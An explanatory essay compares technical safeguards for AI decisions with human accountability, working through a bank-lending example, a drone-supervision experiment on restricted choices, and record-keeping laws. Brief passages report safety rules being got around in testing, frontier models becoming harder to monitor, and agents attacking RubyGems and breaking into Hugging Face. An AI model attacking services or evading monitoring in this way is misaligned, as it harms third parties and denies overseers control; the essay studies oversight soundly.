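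Restricted permissions limit what a system can do, whatever output it produces. The bank could have let its system approve loans but required it to send every potential refusal to an employee. This would have stopped the system from refusing the shopkeeper by itself, even though nobody had foreseen that it would mark down her wholesaler's customers. But each restriction also leaves employees with some of the work the bank wanted to automate.

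A filter is a separate check that blocks particular inputs or outputs. For example, it could hold back any loan refusal in which the recorded income differs from the payslips. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the British government in December 2025, reports that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers could still get past the protections of every system they tested. These results concern people trying to defeat the safeguards, so they give little indication of how many ordinary lending errors a filter would catch.

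Automatic monitoring tracks a system while it runs and can halt it or alert a person. It can reveal patterns across many decisions that an employee reviewing one file at a time would miss. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

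Explanation tools show which facts most influenced an output. They prevent nothing by themselves, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Even with an accurate explanation of how the system arrived at a score, the bank still has to decide whether it should be using that score to refuse people.

### A point-by-point comparison

| | Technical safeguards | Human accountability |
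|---|---|---|
| When they act | Before release and during use | Before a decision, if people expect to answer for it; otherwise after the harm |
| Which errors they catch | Mostly errors that someone anticipated or can measure, though restrictions also limit unforeseen ones | Errors that a reviewer, victim or investigator notices, including some that nobody anticipated |
| Speed and scale | Often a fraction of a second, on every decision | From seconds for a review to years for a lawsuit, usually on a small share of decisions |
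| Cost | Mainly building and updating them | Mainly staff time, hearings and compensation for each case |
| How they fail | The same way in every similar case, often unnoticed | Unevenly, through tiredness, deference to the system or victims who never complain |
| Who can challenge them | Mainly people with access to the software | Applicants, regulators, journalists and courts, if they can get the evidence |
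| Whether they repair harm | No, though they can stop it from recurring | Yes, through a fresh decision, an apology or compensation |

Which safeguard costs less depends largely on the number of decisions. Suppose a filter costs 200,000 euros to build and 1 cent per application to run, while an employee's check costs 5 euros per application. The filter is cheaper once the bank has handled more than about 40,000 applications. For a small lender with 2,000 applications a year, the employee would be cheaper for the first 20 years, even without counting the cost of updating the filter.

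People can also oversee more than one AI decision at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of human oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report (real-time oversight), a system designer might notice that accuracy has fallen over several weeks (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system (compliance oversight). Only the radiologist has to work as fast as the AI system. The other two act more slowly, but their decisions affect every later patient.

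Waiting for human review can be dangerous. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, note that it may delay urgent medical decisions, and they recommend matching the kind of oversight to the risk. People would take part in high- and medium-risk decisions, but would only monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looked wrong. However, risk and urgency often occur together, so an emergency ward may have too little time to carefully review the decisions that most need it.

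The two approaches also differ in what a loan applicant can dispute. She can tell a loan officer that her income figure is wrong, but she can hardly object to the threshold at which a filter holds back a refusal, because she probably doesn't know the filter exists. Someone at the bank or the developer chose that threshold, and accountability gives her or a regulator a way to make that person defend it.

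### When a second check helps

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram from the International AI Safety Report that compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. An extra layer therefore adds less protection if its holes are in the same places as those in the other layers.

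Suppose the bank's system produces 1,000 bad decisions and a filter stops 950 of them. An employee then checks the decisions the filter let through.

| Protection | Bad decisions that remain |
|---|---|
| Filter alone | 50 |
| Filter, then an employee who catches 80% of what it missed | 10 |
| Filter, then an employee who catches 20% of what it missed | 40 |
| Filter, then an employee who sees only what it stopped | 50 |

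The 20% figure is realistic if the filter misses the hard cases. The filter will easily stop a refusal based on a mistyped income, and so would a person. It may pass a refusal based on a misleading pattern in the repayment records, which a person would also find hard to see.

A general test of the employee could hide this weakness. If he caught 790 of the 950 bad decisions that the filter stops but only 10 of the 50 that it misses, he would catch 800 of the 1,000, or 80%. A manager who multiplied the filter's 5% miss rate by the employee's 20% miss rate would expect 10 bad decisions to get past both, but 40 would. To find the true number, the bank has to test the employee on the bad decisions that the filter misses.

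In the last row of the table, people review only the cases that a machine has flagged, which is a common way to save time. This can help them sort real errors from false alarms, but they will never see the 50 errors that raised no alarm.

A good filter also makes the remaining errors rarer and therefore harder to find. Suppose the 1,000 bad decisions were among 100,000 and the filter stopped no good ones. Bad decisions would fall from one file in 100 to one in 1,981, so an employee who spent forty seconds on each file would read for about 22 hours to find one. Few people could stay alert for that long. The bank would do better to have him study fewer files closely, some chosen at random and others because they resemble errors the filter has missed before.

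### When people relax because another check exists

An employee who knows that a filter has already examined a file may read it less carefully, a form of automation bias. Even so, a good filter leaves the bank with fewer bad decisions. If the employee alone would catch 80% of the 1,000 bad decisions, 200 would remain. Adding the filter would reduce that to at most 50, even if he stopped reading the files altogether.

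A poor filter can leave the bank worse off. Suppose the filter misses 300 of the 1,000 bad decisions, and the employee, who trusts it, catches only 20% of those. Then 240 bad decisions remain, compared with 200 when he worked alone. If he catches only 20% of what reaches him, any filter that misses more than a quarter of the bad decisions is worse than no filter. Managers might not notice, because they would still see a long list of errors the filter had stopped.

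Engineers can also become less careful if they expect a person to catch what the system misses. In Tempe, Uber's engineers relied on the operator to make up for gaps in the driving system, while she left the driving to the car, so neither safeguard was reliable when the other failed.

Staff may also work around a safeguard that leaves them no say. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study by Strich and colleagues in which loan officers mainly entered customers' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the details to get the decision they wanted. They may have been helping customers whom the system misjudged, but with false entries in the bank's records, an investigator could no longer tell whether the system or the officer had caused a bad loan.

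### Taking choices away from the overseer

A designer can remove the options that the system considers dangerous instead of hoping that overseers will choose well. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's accuracy and sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online to supervise a simulated self-flying delivery drone and analysed the results of 274.

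Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from the drone, along with readings such as its battery level, the wind speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Towards the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as a failed camera or trees ahead. A sound warned the participant, and ten seconds later six actions appeared on the screen: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

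A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI system never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash before answering questions about who was responsible for it.

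| Permitted actions | Accuracy in the first nine videos | Felt responsibility for the final crash |
|---|---|---|
| One | Higher than in every other group | Lower than in every other group |
| Two, four or six | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |

Participants with a single permitted action also decided faster. They felt less strongly that they had caused the crash and reported knowing less about why it happened. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility were no higher than those of the other groups, so they did not simply shift their own share to the developer. Faas and colleagues say participants did not shift it to the AI system either, but they also report a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups in how responsible they considered the system.

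The accuracy result follows almost directly from the design. In the nine videos that counted, the only working button was always the right one, so participants only had to press it in time. A real system would sometimes leave only a wrong action, and the best its overseer could do then would be to reject it. Participants with one option rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, but the recommendations they saw were nearly always good, so this does not show how often they would reject a bad one.

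Surprisingly, removing four wrong actions from the six options brought no significant gain in accuracy. People under time pressure still struggled to choose between the remaining two. In this experiment, restrictions improved accuracy only when they left the person nothing to decide, so a designer can't assume that a few restrictions will make an overseer much safer.

The earlier paper on the same experiment also reports that the one-action group found the work less meaningful and felt less free to make their own decisions, and that both differences grew as the session went on. Among people who had a choice, each additional point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with accuracy about five percentage points higher. Faas and colleagues therefore think motivation deserves more attention, although doing well may have made people feel more in control. The session lasted about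 40 minutes, so the effect of doing such work for years is unknown.

### What a feeling of responsibility shows

Nobody could have prevented the drone crash in the final video, but participants with six options felt more responsible for it than participants with one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having options, whether or not any of the options would have helped.

Employers could therefore easily make overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and warn against them. For example, a bank could let its employee choose only between "refuse" and "refuse and suggest a smaller loan" on an application that deserved approval. He might feel that the decision was his and accept the blame for it, although he had no way to approve the loan.

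People can also make the opposite mistake. An employee who skims every file may feel no responsibility for the errors he confirms, but he can still deserve blame if he had the time and authority to read the files properly.

Feeling responsible could still motivate people to be careful, since pilots who said they felt accountable checked their instruments more. The drone experiment cannot show whether feeling responsible made participants more careful, because they rated their responsibility only once, after the last crash. They were also not experts, nothing real was at stake, and nobody was going to ask them to justify their choices, so the experiment did not test how people behave when they have to answer to somebody.

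Faas and colleagues also infer that participants treated the AI system as a moral agent, because they held it as responsible as its developer. The evidence doesn't support this inference, because participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", which could mean only that the system caused the crash. People also say that faulty brakes were responsible for a crash, without considering the brakes moral agents.

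The ratings are more useful as a warning to the organisation. If overseers report that they could not have changed the result, a manager should check whether they are right. If they are, the organisation should either give them a real way to change results or stop naming them as the decision-makers.

### What each needs from the other

Accountability depends on records that only technical systems can keep at this scale. The investigators in Tempe could time the operator's movements to a fraction of a second because equipment in the car had recorded them. The bank would need similar records to answer the shopkeeper. Its AI system updates itself every night, so the bank would need to have kept the version that scored her application, the data it used, and a note of what the employee saw. If the bank kept only the latest version, running her application again could produce a different score,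 and nobody could tell her what had gone wrong.

ComplexDiscovery, a publication about legal technology, points out that the staff who set an organisation's record-keeping policies determine years in advance which questions its records can answer. The organisation that might be at fault usually decides what to record, and it also holds the records afterwards. A court can order it to hand over logs (records of what the system did) only if they exist.

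American state laws only partly address this. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier AI to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Even the duty to report can be uncertain. LawAI, a research organisation, found it unclear whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had to be reported under these laws.

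*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and that independent researchers discovered this only months later. Until then, nobody could ask OpenAI to explain the attack. O'Keefe and Winter argue that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise, because accountability depends on that scrutiny.

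Technical safeguards depend on accountability in turn, because someone needs a reason to pay for them. A bank that compensates few of the people it wrongly refuses saves money by going without a filter, just as it would by skipping the employee's check. Audits can provide that reason earlier than lawsuits do. Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year, so they must be ready to show an outsider their safeguards even if nobody has been hurt.

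The AI Security Institute's response to its own incident shows how answering for a failure can lead to better engineering. After pausing its riskiest cybersecurity tests, it committed in a public report in August 2026 to making three changes before resuming them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made all three by 1 October: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests. The incident was alarming enough that staff might have made the changes without a public report, but the published commitments gave outsiders a list to check and made it harder for the institute to resume early.

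### Does accountability excuse weak engineering?

Some critics think that making people answer for AI decisions distracts from building better systems. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, gives the example of a police AI system that sends too many officers into minority neighbourhoods. The usual reaction is to have people second-guess its recommendations. Santoro argues that this doesn't fix the cause, which lies in the data, the facts the system uses to estimate risk and the goals its designers gave it. He also thinks that people who intervene at the last moment are often too slow and inconsistent, and may share the biases the system was meant to correct.

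The criticism is right about organisations that hold somebody accountable who cannot change the design. If the bank's employee takes the blame for each wrongful refusal, the developer can leave the fault in place without facing consequences. Green criticised official oversight policies for much the same reason.

The incentive is quite different if the developer has to pay for the harm. In the earlier example, a correction costing 100,000 euros would prevent 15 million euros of expected harm across all the banks. The developer would gain from making it even if it expected to pay for only 1% of that harm, or 150,000 euros. Holding the developer liable would then lead to better engineering, whereas holding the employee responsible would be a substitute for it.

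Santoro does not want less accountability. When a system fails, he wants people to ask why its designers did not anticipate the failure. This would put the question to the people who can prevent the next failure. However, the standard is demanding if designers are expected to anticipate everything, and it leaves out deployers. If a developer designed a system well for large loans and warned banks not to use it for small ones, a bank that ignored the warning should be held accountable.

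There is less evidence that accountability improves engineering than evidence that misplaced accountability protects bad engineering. Uber changed its cars and procedures after the death in Tempe, although prosecutors charged only the driver. Bad publicity or the federal investigation may have been enough to prompt those changes. Isolating the effect of liability would require comparing similar companies under different liability rules, and such comparisons are hard to find for AI.

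### Does good engineering make accountability unnecessary?

Santoro's article also contains the best argument for relying on engineering. He imagines a system that watches vehicles for terrorist threats. White vans are too common to be suspicious in themselves, but officers on the street may notice an unusual combination of route, timing and driving. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide people, developers can build them into the system too, and it will apply them more consistently than tired officers do.

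The bank could act on the same advice. Its branch managers know that a bankruptcy after a natural disaster is weak evidence of how well a customer handles money, so the developer could add the cause of each bankruptcy to the data. But a manager had to notice the mistake first, probably after a customer complained. Engineers can build in what people have already learned, but they still need complaints and investigations to find out what else the system overlooks.

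Even a well-engineered system serves a goal that somebody chose. A lending system that turns away good borrowers to avoid bad ones may be working as its designers intended. Testing it against the bank's targets will not reveal a fault, because the dispute is about the targets themselves. Applicants who think the bank should accept more risk need a person who has to defend those targets, and more accurate software would not give them one.

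Outsiders also need a way to find out whether the engineering is good. According to CADE, the International AI Safety Report noted that developers often keep control of key information about their systems. A developer's assurance is more credible if an auditor can examine the evidence and the developer faces consequences for misleading them. Assurances can also go out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk.

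Even an excellent system will harm some people. A system that makes one mistake per thousand decisions wrongs 1,000 people over a million decisions, and improving it later does not help them. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts a case that shows how serious a single mistake can be. In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps after AI had linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The police officers and prosecutors who handled the case did not prevent this harm, but it took a judge to end it, and only people or institutions can compensate her.

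Good engineering can make a person's approval of each decision unnecessary. When the drone's AI system was always right and left only one action to choose, the participant added nothing but a delay. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases. If tests on real cases show that an employee's approval adds no accuracy, the bank could drop it for low-risk loans and spend the money on audits and a better appeal process. The bank would still have to answer for the refusals, and it could no longer cite an employee's approval in its defense.

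Technical safeguards become more important relative to accountability when the harm could not be repaired. No company could pay for the largest disasters, so the threat of liability does little to prevent them, and restrictions on what a system can do have to work the first time. In such cases accountability can help only beforehand, for example by requiring a developer to show its test results to an independent auditor who can delay the release.
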